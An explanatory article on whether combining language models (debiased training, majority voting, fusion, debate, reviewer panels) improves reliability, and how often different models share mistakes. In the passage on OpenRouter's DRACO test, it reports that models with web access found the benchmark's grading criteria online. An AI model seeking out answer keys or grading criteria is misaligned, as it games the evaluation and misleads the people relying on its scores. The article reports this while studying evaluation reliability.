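Today's much larger models are more stable, but Faghih and colleagues' tests showed that they still change some of their answers when only the wording changes. Changes to the characters themselves, such as styled letters, also remain a problem, and making models larger does little to solve it.

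### Training with a model that takes the shortcut

If we know which shortcut networks learn, we can train against it. In Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), the first step is to build a deliberately naive model that knows only the shortcut. For SQuAD, this model scores each sentence in the passage by how many distinctive words it shares with the question. The main network then trains alongside it. For each training example, the two models' probabilities are multiplied:

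combined probability of answer y ∝ p(y) × b(y)

where p comes from the main network, b comes from the naive model, and ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main network, to make the combined answer correct. Afterwards the naive model is thrown away, and the main network answers alone.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the main network gives each a probability of 50%. If the naive model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the combined probability is also 90%, so the error is small and the main network changes little. If the naive model gives the right answer only 10%, the combined probability is 10%, and the correction to the main network's output is nine times as large. The main network therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails, and gains little by learning the shortcut.

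Clark and colleagues call this method an ensemble, but its purpose is almost the opposite of averaging. A deep ensemble keeps all its members and relies on them making different errors. This method includes one member because of the errors it makes, and combines the members only during training. The finished system therefore takes no more computation to run than a single network. It can also correct an error that every ordinarily trained network makes, which averaging can't do.

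Multiplying the probabilities has a mathematical justification. If the shortcut's clues and the rest of the input are independent once we know the right answer, the probability of an answer given the whole input is proportional to its probability given the rest, times its probability given the shortcut, divided by how common that answer is. When all answers are equally common, the division makes no difference, so the product is correct if the main network supplies the probability based on the rest.

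In practice the independence assumption often fails. In an artificial test with three possible labels, the main network could sometimes detect from other clues that the shortcut was wrong. It learned to cancel the naive model's contribution, and when it later ran alone, it assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label suggested by the shortcut, instead of the correct one third. Clark and colleagues therefore trained the network to set the naive model's weight for each example. On SQuAD it set the weight close to zero, so they added a penalty to prevent this.

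The results for the updated BiDAF were:

| Training | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.6 | 42.5 | 53.9 |
| Simple product | 78.6 | 47.2 | 57.7 |
| Learned weight with penalty | 75.9 | 51.8 | 60.7 |

With the last method, the loss under AddOneSent fell from 26.7 points to 15.3. About 7 points of that drop came from better answers on the altered passages, and the rest came from a lower score on ordinary questions. BiDAF did slightly better on AddOneSent than a normally trained BERT-base, although it scored almost 13 points lower on ordinary questions.

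The 9-point gain on AddSent is probably optimistic. Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on the test set because they had no other suitable data. They also made the naive model ignore numbers and pronouns, a choice based on how the distracting sentences had been written. Without that choice the gain was 5.8 points, and the simple product, which has no penalty to tune, gained only 1.9.

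A simpler method did better on HANS. It weights each training example by 1 minus the probability that the naive model assigns to the right answer. This raised BERT-base's accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, while the simple product reached 67.9%. Both methods lowered ordinary accuracy by about a point.

### When nobody has identified the shortcut

Building a naive model by hand requires someone to discover the shortcut first. Sanh and colleagues avoided this by using the tiny BERT mentioned above, assuming that a network with little capacity will learn the easiest patterns. They fine-tuned it normally and examined 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. In 43% of these, it had apparently treated a negative word such as "not" as a sign of contradiction. In another 43%, it had predicted that one sentence implied the other when the two shared many words. Researchers had already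 identified both shortcuts by hand, but the tiny network learned them without anyone specifying them.

They then trained BERT-base with the simple product, using the tiny network as the naive model. On HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4%. A vote among normally trained runs could score at most about 53%, twice their average, and would probably score far lower.

The improvement came with a drop in accuracy from 98.1% to 81.1% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut works, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary examples. HANS has equal numbers of pairs where the shortcut works and where it fails, and accuracy over the whole set rose by about 6 points. Mixing in some normal training kept accuracy on ordinary examples at 83.3%, but the model then got only 41.4% of the difficult pairs right.

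Scores on SQuAD with distracting sentences improved much less. The simple product left BERT-base's AddOneSent score almost unchanged, at 58.4, and lowered its ordinary SQuAD score from 88.7 to 83.1. With some normal training mixed in, it scored 61.0 on AddOneSent and 86.5 on ordinary SQuAD. The tiny network may have learned useful reading skills from SQuAD as well as shortcuts, in which case training against it would discourage both.

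When Sanh and colleagues used a stronger naive model, with 41 million weights, the main network got 97% of the difficult HANS pairs right but only 3% of the easy ones and 28% of ordinary examples. It had learned to reject the shortcut's answer almost every time, even when that answer was correct. A high score on pairs where a shortcut fails therefore doesn't show that a network understands the sentences.

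These methods also need training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In an artificial experiment, Sanh and colleagues added to each training example a label that gave the correct answer with a chosen probability. Training against the tiny network helped when most of these labels were correct, but the benefit collapsed as the share of correct labels approached 100%, because the main network had almost no examples left from which to learn anything else.

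### Gains and costs compared

The gains in this table come from different tests, so their sizes can be compared only within the same test. "Points" are F1 points on SQuAD and its variants and percentage points of accuracy on the other tests.

| Change | Error it targets | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the reading systems of 2017 | Chance differences between runs | 3.0 points on ordinary SQuAD, 0.9 on AddOneSent | Running every member |
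| Combining 7 BERT-large networks | Chance differences between runs | 0.9 points on ordinary SQuAD | Seven times the computing |
| Adding ELMo | Ignoring context in a word's meaning | 4.7 points on ordinary SQuAD | Pre-training and running two language models |
| Replacing BiDAF with BERT-base | Too little knowledge of language | 8.1 points on ordinary SQuAD, 4.9 on AddOneSent | Pre-training on 3.3 billion words |
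| Reading bytes in patches | Typos and odd capitals | About 8 points on altered HellaSwag | Slower training in some designs |
| Converting styled characters to plain ones | Unfamiliar forms of letters | 11% of accuracy lost, against 51–61% with other tokenizers | The model can't write styled characters |
| Training on noisy text | Typos and missing words | Up to 19% higher accuracy under noise | Preparing suitable noisy examples |
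| Training BiDAF against a hand-built naive model | Matching words with the question | 9.3 points on AddSent, 6.8 on AddOneSent | 4.7 points on ordinary SQuAD |
| Training BERT-base against a tiny network | Shortcuts nobody has identified | 29.7 points on HANS pairs where the shortcut fails | 17.0 points where it works, 3.1 on ordinary examples |

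## Does combining answers from large language models make them more reliable?

Most people who use large language models can't retrain them or change their tokenizers, but they can ask for more than one answer. They can sample one model repeatedly, reword the question, or ask models from different developers. They can also have a model merge the answers or let the models discuss them. Each method needs extra computing for every question, so it is worth using only if it makes the final answer right more often, or at least more consistent.

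### Many samples from one model

Self-consistency became popular because of its results in mathematics. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most frequent final answer. Accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 12.2 on algebra questions and by 3.9 on school science questions. Models often failed on such problems then, so voting had many more errors to correct than it would today.

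Condorcet's theorem applies almost perfectly here, because repeated samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws. With enough samples, self-consistency therefore removes the randomness of sampling and returns the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct.

Voting suits math problems better than yes/no questions, because wrong numerical answers can differ from one another, so the right one can win with less than half of the votes.

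Models' mistakes don't always scatter across different answers, though. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, took 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The most frequent answer was wrong on 4 to 26% of the problems, depending on the model. On those problems, a single wrong answer made up 65 to 87% of the wrong samples, so the vote would often have looked convincing to a user. On AIME, a harder competition, that share was 20 to 63%, so the votes were more scattered and gave more warning that the winning answer might be wrong.

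Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that sampling works in mathematics because a checker, such as a program that runs code or verifies a proof, can pick out the right answer. This is true of methods that use a checker, but self-consistency doesn't use one and works when the right answer is the most frequent among the samples.

Agreement among samples is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but it is often weak. It tends to be most informative for mid-range models, whose answers still vary from sample to sample. A very consistent model can give the same wrong answer almost every time.

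### When more samples don't help

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested voting on questions for which no automatic checker exists. They used five open models from three families (Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen), with between 4 billion and 235 billion weights. Each model answered each question 25 times. The questions came from four sources:

- BoolQ, a set of factual yes/no questions;
- Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense;
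- the yes/no questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts to be very hard for AI;
- forecasting questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended.

The table compares a single answer with a majority vote over 25 answers from the same model. The accuracies are averaged over the models, and the last column shows how much the vote changed the accuracy of individual models.

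| Questions | Number | One answer | Vote of 25 | Change for individual models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 72.0% | 73.6% | −0.1 to +5.9 |
| Com2Sense (four models) | 100 | 63.7% | 46.4% | −23.8 to +1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35 | 19.7% | 18.9% | −3.1 to +1.6 |
| Forecasts | 100 | 50.7% | 50.1% | −3.9 to +1.2 |

The forecasting results are the easiest to interpret because the models did no better than guessing, and voting can't supply knowledge that the models lack.

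Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are low partly because its developers rejected draft questions that leading models answered correctly. As a result, a model's usual answer to the remaining yes/no questions tended to be wrong. Newer models also scored far below 50%, which suggests that they share errors with the models used for the selection. But this result is weak evidence of how often voting fails on questions chosen in other ways.

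The large drop on Com2Sense is hard to explain. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, was right in 65.0% of single answers but only 41.2% of votes. This is possible only if its answers were nearly unanimous whenever the vote was right and split about 60 to 40 whenever the vote was wrong. Such close splits would be surprising, because the models' most frequent answers were otherwise very stable. Only 2.9% of them changed when the researchers raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.7 to 1.0. The single answers and the votes may therefore have come from different prompts.

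Each set had at most 100 questions, so the margin of error for a vote's accuracy was often about 9 points either way. The test could have missed a real improvement of a few points, but that would be a small gain for 25 times the computing.

### One question in several wordings

Repeated sampling asks the question in the same words each time, so a misleading phrase affects every sample. Wording the question in several ways and taking a vote among the answers should reduce this oversensitivity to wording.

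Suppose 80% of the possible wordings of a question lead a model to the right answer. If two people each choose a wording at random, there is a 32% chance that only one of them gets the right answer. If each person instead takes a majority vote over five random wordings, that chance falls to 11%. Voting also raises accuracy on this question from 80% to 94%.

Now suppose only 20% of the wordings lead to the right answer. The chance that the two people get different results falls by the same amount, but accuracy drops from 20% to 6%. Voting makes the model steadier in both cases, but its effect on overall accuracy depends on how many questions there are of each kind.

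In Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase tests, taking GPT-4.1's most frequent grade across all wordings of a question barely changed its overall score on short factual questions, because about as many questions went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A real vote would count answers instead of grades, so it could do somewhat better if the wrong answers varied between wordings. Still, the result suggests that combining wordings mainly makes a model more consistent.

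Rewording the question also doesn't remove misleading text elsewhere in the prompt. In the bakery example, the sentence about the bookshop would stay in the passage, and if it misled the model under most wordings, the vote would be wrong too. Someone also has to check that every rewording keeps the original meaning, or the vote will mix answers to different questions.

### Polling models from different developers

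Models from different developers differ in their training data and design as well as in chance, so they might correct errors that one model repeats. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled the answers of all five models, which gave 125 votes per question, and compared five ways of choosing an answer:

- a majority vote;
- the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by stated confidence;
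- a vote weighted by how popular each model expected its answer to be;
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one with more votes than the models had predicted.

The last of these rules can pick the right answer even when most voters are wrong. Suppose 80% of people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% of people to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%. Philadelphia gets only 80% of the votes, fewer than predicted, so the rule correctly rejects it.

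None of the five rules was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and a rule that helped on one set of questions often hurt on another. The surprisingly popular rule requires a minority that knows the right answer and expects the majority to get it wrong, but the models seldom split this way. Choosing the opposite of the rule's answer would have been right 80% of the time on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but was no better than guessing on the other sets.

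Confidence failed to show which answers were right because it was almost as closely related to agreement among the models as to correctness. The models could predict other models' answers much better than they could tell whether an answer was true. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that when a system predicts wide agreement on a difficult question, it could treat this as a warning and look up sources or pass the question to a person.

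### Weak models in a Colombian law exam

The Colombian law test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows that a vote can be useful to someone who doesn't know which model to trust. The vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the models averaged 74.6% individually, and it beat 11 of them. Someone who already knew that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest would have done better using it alone, since it scored 90.5%.

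The weakest model scored only 57.7%, yet its vote counted as much as the strongest one's, and the models also shared many errors.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the 305 multiple-choice questions, and every model was wrong on the other five. In two of those five, the correct option was something like "both" or "none of these". The models tended to prefer a specific, plausible option, and voting can't correct a tendency they share. A third question referred to a government resolution that the models had not been given. Of the last two, one was ambiguous and the other concerned a disputed legal doctrine, so the errors may be due more to the exam than to the models.

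The 98.4% also overstates the models' combined ability. With four options and 15 models, some model will sometimes pick the right option by luck or for a bad reason. An oracle would count that as a success, but a user would have no way to recognise that the answer was right.

### What separates useful votes from harmful ones

These results fit the rule that voting helps when the right answer is the most common one on most questions where members disagree. Open-ended mathematics problems often meet this condition because the wrong answers can differ from one another. Questions about subjects with a popular misconception don't meet it, and adding members that share the misconception makes the wrong answer look more certain.

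Combining models of similar strength keeps weak models from outvoting a strong one, but the models can still make the same errors.

Turkmen and colleagues propose building an ensemble one model at a time. Their method starts with the model whose answers give the most information about the correct answer, measured on questions with known answers. At each further step, it adds the model that provides the most information beyond what the group already gives. A fairly accurate model that nearly always agrees with the group adds little, so the method may choose a less accurate model instead.

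Choosing the models that differ most would not achieve the same thing. Turkmen and colleagues show that a rule for combining answers can sometimes use related errors if it accounts for their pattern. For example, if two models tend to be wrong together on questions where a third gives a certain answer, the rule can be trained to discount their answers in those cases. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, their method did better than choosing the most accurate models for the same number of calls. A plain majority vote can't use such patterns, and learning them takes labelled questions similar to the ones users will ask.

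Voting also requires answers that can be counted. The Colombian benchmark included 737 questions for the models to answer in their own words. On these, no model averaged above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct. Two free-text answers can reach the same conclusion but cite different laws, so combining them requires a way to merge text.

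### Merging text while the models write it

One way to combine models' answers is to average their probabilities for each token as they write. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, traced failures of this method to two causes. Sometimes tokens from different vocabularies are matched incorrectly, which makes the models appear to disagree strongly about the next token. In other cases, a model that is unsure and differs greatly from the rest pulls the average in the wrong direction.

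One method of combining models gives less weight to tokens on which the models disagree sharply, and more weight to models that are confident and close to the others. This improved results across several tests and combinations of models. But favouring agreement can't help when the models agree on an error, and when only one model is right, it will reduce that model's influence.

### Fusion and OpenRouter's test

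Fusion combines the member models' answers after they are complete. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models from many developers, offers it as a product. OpenRouter sends a user's question to several models at once, each of which can search the web. A judge model then reads all their answers and lists where they agree, where they conflict, what only one of them found and what they all left out. Finally, a model writes a new answer based on this analysis.

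*Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported OpenRouter's first test in May 2026, which used DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields including law, medicine and finance. A panel of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 66.0, while GPT-5.5 alone scored 60.4 and Opus 4.7 alone 50.3. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as a third member did not improve the overall score, which was 65.9. Scores rose by 2.4 points on academic tasks and fell by 2.7 on general knowledge, but with only about ten tasks per field, changes of that size may be due to chance.

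OpenRouter has a commercial interest in these results, since it charges for every model in a panel. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each answer three times against about 39 criteria per task. Some criteria subtract points for errors, so a long answer doesn't automatically score well. According to DRACO's developers, changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, but the ranking of systems stays roughly the same.

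In June, OpenRouter published new results with a test that the first version lacked. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 was fused with itself. Opus answered each task twice and then wrote the final answer, as it did for every other panel in the table.

| Panel in June 2026 | Score | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5 | 58.8 |
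| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 | 60.3 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 69.0 | 65.3 |

Fusing Opus with itself gained 6.7 points. Replacing one of the two Opus answers with one from GPT-5.5 added another 2.1, and including Gemini added 0.7. About three quarters of the 8.8-point difference between Opus alone and the panel with GPT-5.5 was therefore available from one model. Without the result for Opus fused with itself, the whole difference could look like a benefit of combining different models.

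Thomas suggests that much of the improvement comes from the merging step. But two runs also search twice and find different sources, so the test doesn't fully separate the benefit of merging from that of doing more research. He also notes that Opus might have scored higher alone if OpenRouter had let it use tools more. A fairer comparison would give a single Opus run twice the searches and let it revise its own answer.

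There are other reasons to be cautious about small differences. Before the June results, OpenRouter discovered that models with web access were finding DRACO's grading criteria online, and blocked the relevant pages. Fable 5's content filters stopped it from completing seven tasks, so its scores cover only the other 93. Between the two tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro's own score also rose from 40.6 to 60.3 and Kimi K2.6's from 27.3 to 53.7, while GPT-5.5's barely changed. The tasks and the grading model were the same, so how OpenRouter ran the models probably affected the scores a lot.

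### One strong model or a mixture

OpenRouter's product follows a method called mixture-of-agents. 高 (2026) explains in *Fable 5 刚被封杀，OpenRouter 用「多模型协作」搞出了「平替天团」* that researchers at the company Together AI proposed it in 2024. Several cheaper models answer in parallel, in one or more layers, and a stronger model then produces the final answer.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the models need to be different. Their version, Self-MoA, samples all the answers from the best model. It beat the ordinary mixture by 6.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to general requests, and by 3.8% on average across tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. They argue that adding weaker models lowers the average quality of the answers the final model works from, and that this often outweighs the benefit of variety.

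OpenRouter's results are compatible with this explanation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same alone, so combining them added variety without lowering quality. The mixture did slightly better than combining two answers from Opus. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 15 points lower than either model, and adding it made little difference.

Fusion can improve an answer in ways that a vote can't, because one run may find a source that another missed and the final answer can use both. This helps most on research tasks, where answers consist of many facts and can be incomplete without being wrong. There is less to merge when a question has one short answer. If every run makes the same mistake, the final model may repeat it.

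Merging can also introduce errors. 高 relays complaints that OpenRouter's judge combined pieces of code that didn't work together, sometimes in different programming languages, because nothing ran the code to check it. Thomas says fusion takes two to three times as long as an ordinary call and is not a replacement for a coding model.

In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, Trask argues from the June results that no single model will ever again be the most capable system, because anyone can add each new model to a weighted combination of existing ones. This is partly convincing, because a combination that can give weak members no weight never has to do worse than its best member. But someone has to find the right weights, and the Colombian vote shows the risk of weighting models equally. Trask says combining different models helps because their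 mistakes tend to cancel out, but in OpenRouter's test, using different models accounted for only a small part of the gain.

### Debate between models

In a debate, each model first answers alone. The models then read one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. After a few rounds, the system takes a vote. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, found that debate did better than a plain vote on arithmetic and school mathematics.

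In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions and found that voting without discussion produced most of the gain usually credited to debate. They also proved that in a simple model of debate, where members move towards the answers they read, discussion increases agreement but leaves a member's expected chance of being right the same from round to round.

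Suppose three models debate a yes/no question by repeatedly copying one another at random until they agree. If two start out right, they agree on the right answer two times in three, and if only one does, they agree on it one time in three. An immediate majority vote would always be right in the first case and always wrong in the second. Across many questions, this kind of debate is exactly as accurate as asking a single model.

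Real models don't copy at random, so a debate can do better if right answers come with more convincing reasons. This is plausible in arithmetic, where a reader can check each step. It is less likely for an obscure fact, where a wrong model can state its answer as confidently as a right one.

### Panels of AI reviewers

Scientific peer review is a practical test of several of these methods together, because reviewers score papers, list weaknesses, read one another's reviews and pass them to someone who decides whether to accept the paper. Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They compared the results with the conferences' records of human reviews and decisions.

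Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did, but combining models helped much less than combining people. A panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

The formula for the effective number of members implies that eight models would be worth roughly 3.0 human reviewers at an error correlation of 0.24, and 2.4 at 0.33, if each model were as accurate as one human and the humans erred independently. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only three or four people. These figures are only illustrative, because human reviewers' errors are also somewhat correlated.

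Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. In a separate experiment, nine models each made a final decision on every paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, but on only 5.8% when they worked from human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but most recommended rejection when given the human reviews instead.

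Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both made the reviewers' judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

These comparisons treat human judgment as the standard, which may be unfair to the models. Reviewers often disagree, and conferences make mistakes. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. A panel of models could therefore disagree with human reviewers because the panel is right. But that wouldn't make the models' errors independent, and good individual reviews don't guarantee that eight of them are much better than one.

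Combining reviews helps more clearly when the aim is to find problems than when it is to settle on a score. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, avoided the need for a human standard by planting 100 known errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 of them and the worst 30, but together the systems found 93. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for contradictions within papers. Adding a second AI review generally helped most, and detection was still improving at six reviews.

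In a pooled list, a problem counts as found if any one system reports it, so the other systems can't outvote a discovery. For the planted errors, this is the same as the oracle's score. But a pooled list can go to a person, who checks each possible problem against the paper and so does the selecting that the models do badly by voting.

How useful this is depends on how many false alarms come with the real problems. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and each additional system adds its own. The seven planted errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Pooling missed more in the conference study, where all eight models together failed to find 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

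## How often do different language models make the same mistake?

A second model can correct the first only if it correctly answers some of the questions the first gets wrong. Researchers count shared mistakes in three ways: how often two models are both wrong, how often both give the same wrong answer, and how often every model in a group is wrong. The three counts can differ widely for the same set of answers.

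*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations. One question asked what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% annual interest, compounded weekly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 gave the correct answer, $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered $53,906.50 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered $53,890.45. Both models were wrong in three of the ten possible pairs, but no two gave the same wrong answer, so the correct answer would win a plurality vote with two of the five votes. If the three wrong models had all answered $53,908.65, that answer would have won instead, even though the number of wrong models would be the same.

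The models each answered 45 to 63% of the test's questions correctly, and the correlations between their failures ranged from about 0.40 to 0.65. These correlations measure only the first kind of overlap, being wrong on the same questions. They also depend on the strict grading, which required answers to match the reference to the last displayed digit. About a third of the errors involved rounding.

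### Agreeing on the wrong option

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picking.

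Even models that choose independently can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose three quarters of all wrong answers to a question go to one option and the other two wrong options share the rest equally. When two independent models are both wrong, they would then pick the same option 59% of the time. The 60% agreement on Helm could therefore partly reflect plausible wrong options, though clustered errors harm a vote just as much whatever causes them.

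When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate. The equation that Kim, Garg and colleagues fitted to the Helm data predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74%. Having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy mattered less and origins mattered more. A shared developer added about 7 points, and a shared base design added 8.

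Even models from different developers may not be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

The same study simulated a job market in which each firm ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with only 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so the 20% isn't a count of mistakes, but it shows that applying to 20 firms can give an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

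### Allowing for chance agreement

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share expected if their errors were independent:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they are always right or wrong on the same questions.

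In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) modified error consistency to address two limitations. The original measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, even though the difference would help a user notice a problem. It also ignores probabilities, so if one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models appear to disagree completely.

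The CAPA measure keeps the formula for κ but redefines both kinds of agreement. Observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is the same chance if, on every question, each model gave the right option its average probability and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. For example, if there are four options and both models give the right one a probability of 80% on average, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28.

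By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

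### Accuracy against diversity

When one model checks another, a mistake that both make goes undetected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of this problem, in which two models separately judge whether a claim is true. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept.

If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then

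false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims with a correlation of 0.36, false agreement is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. But if the less correlated models each accept 23% of false claims, false agreement is 9.9%, slightly more than the original 9.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% would reduce false agreement further, to 6.8%.

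Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion weights, on five datasets. They mainly used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a claim) and estimate whether the claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and for false claims. A logistic probe learns the weights that best separate true claims from false ones.

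| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for both kinds of probe, but false agreement barely fell for one kind and rose slightly for the other. This is partly because two families had only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in mixed pairs. With those two models excluded, mixing families still lowered false agreement by only about 1 point with mass-mean probes and left it at 8.4% with logistic probes. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so finding a good pair would help a user much more than simply choosing models from different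 families.

Accuracy also explains why the probes did better than the models' own yes/no answers. When both methods accepted claims equally often, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. The independent part fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, both must have accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs of opposite claims to calculate a minimum rate of false agreement. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims the models jointly accepted in their yes/no answers were false, but contradictions could prove only 2 to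 11% false.

### Questions that no model could get right

These counts depend on a correct answer key. In June 2026 Chen reported that all 67 models in his study had failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, but an audit later traced all 17 cases to evaluation errors, so they are not evidence of a shared blind spot. In September he updated his summary of the work, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), and the corrected number of problems that every model failed is zero. One of the 17 cases involved an answer that was cut short, and the other 16 were grading defects, such as reference answers in the form "x=5" or "864 inches²", which no response could match.

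The correction also removes Chen's evidence that models fail together more than twice as often as their pairwise correlations predict, because that excess came from the same 17 problems. Accurate grading raised the best model's score from 83.6% to 98.8%, so choosing perfectly among the models' answers could add only about 1 point.

The pattern was similar on his other tests. Chen found no question that every model got wrong on a harder set of mathematics problems, the AIME competition, the graduate-level science test GPQA or competitive programming. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, every model got one question in 124 wrong, and the people who checked that question considered it ambiguous. Chen also removed the answer options from some of the science questions and excluded those that made no sense without them. At least one model answered each of the remaining 54 correctly, but under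 the strictest grading rule, which required all five AI judges to accept an answer, every model failed on the same four.

None of the 330 problems defeated all 67 models, so the true rate of such problems is probably below 1%, though not necessarily zero. If it were 1%, a sample of 330 would contain none about 4% of the time. The rate would be higher for a group of three or five models, which has fewer chances to include a correct answer.

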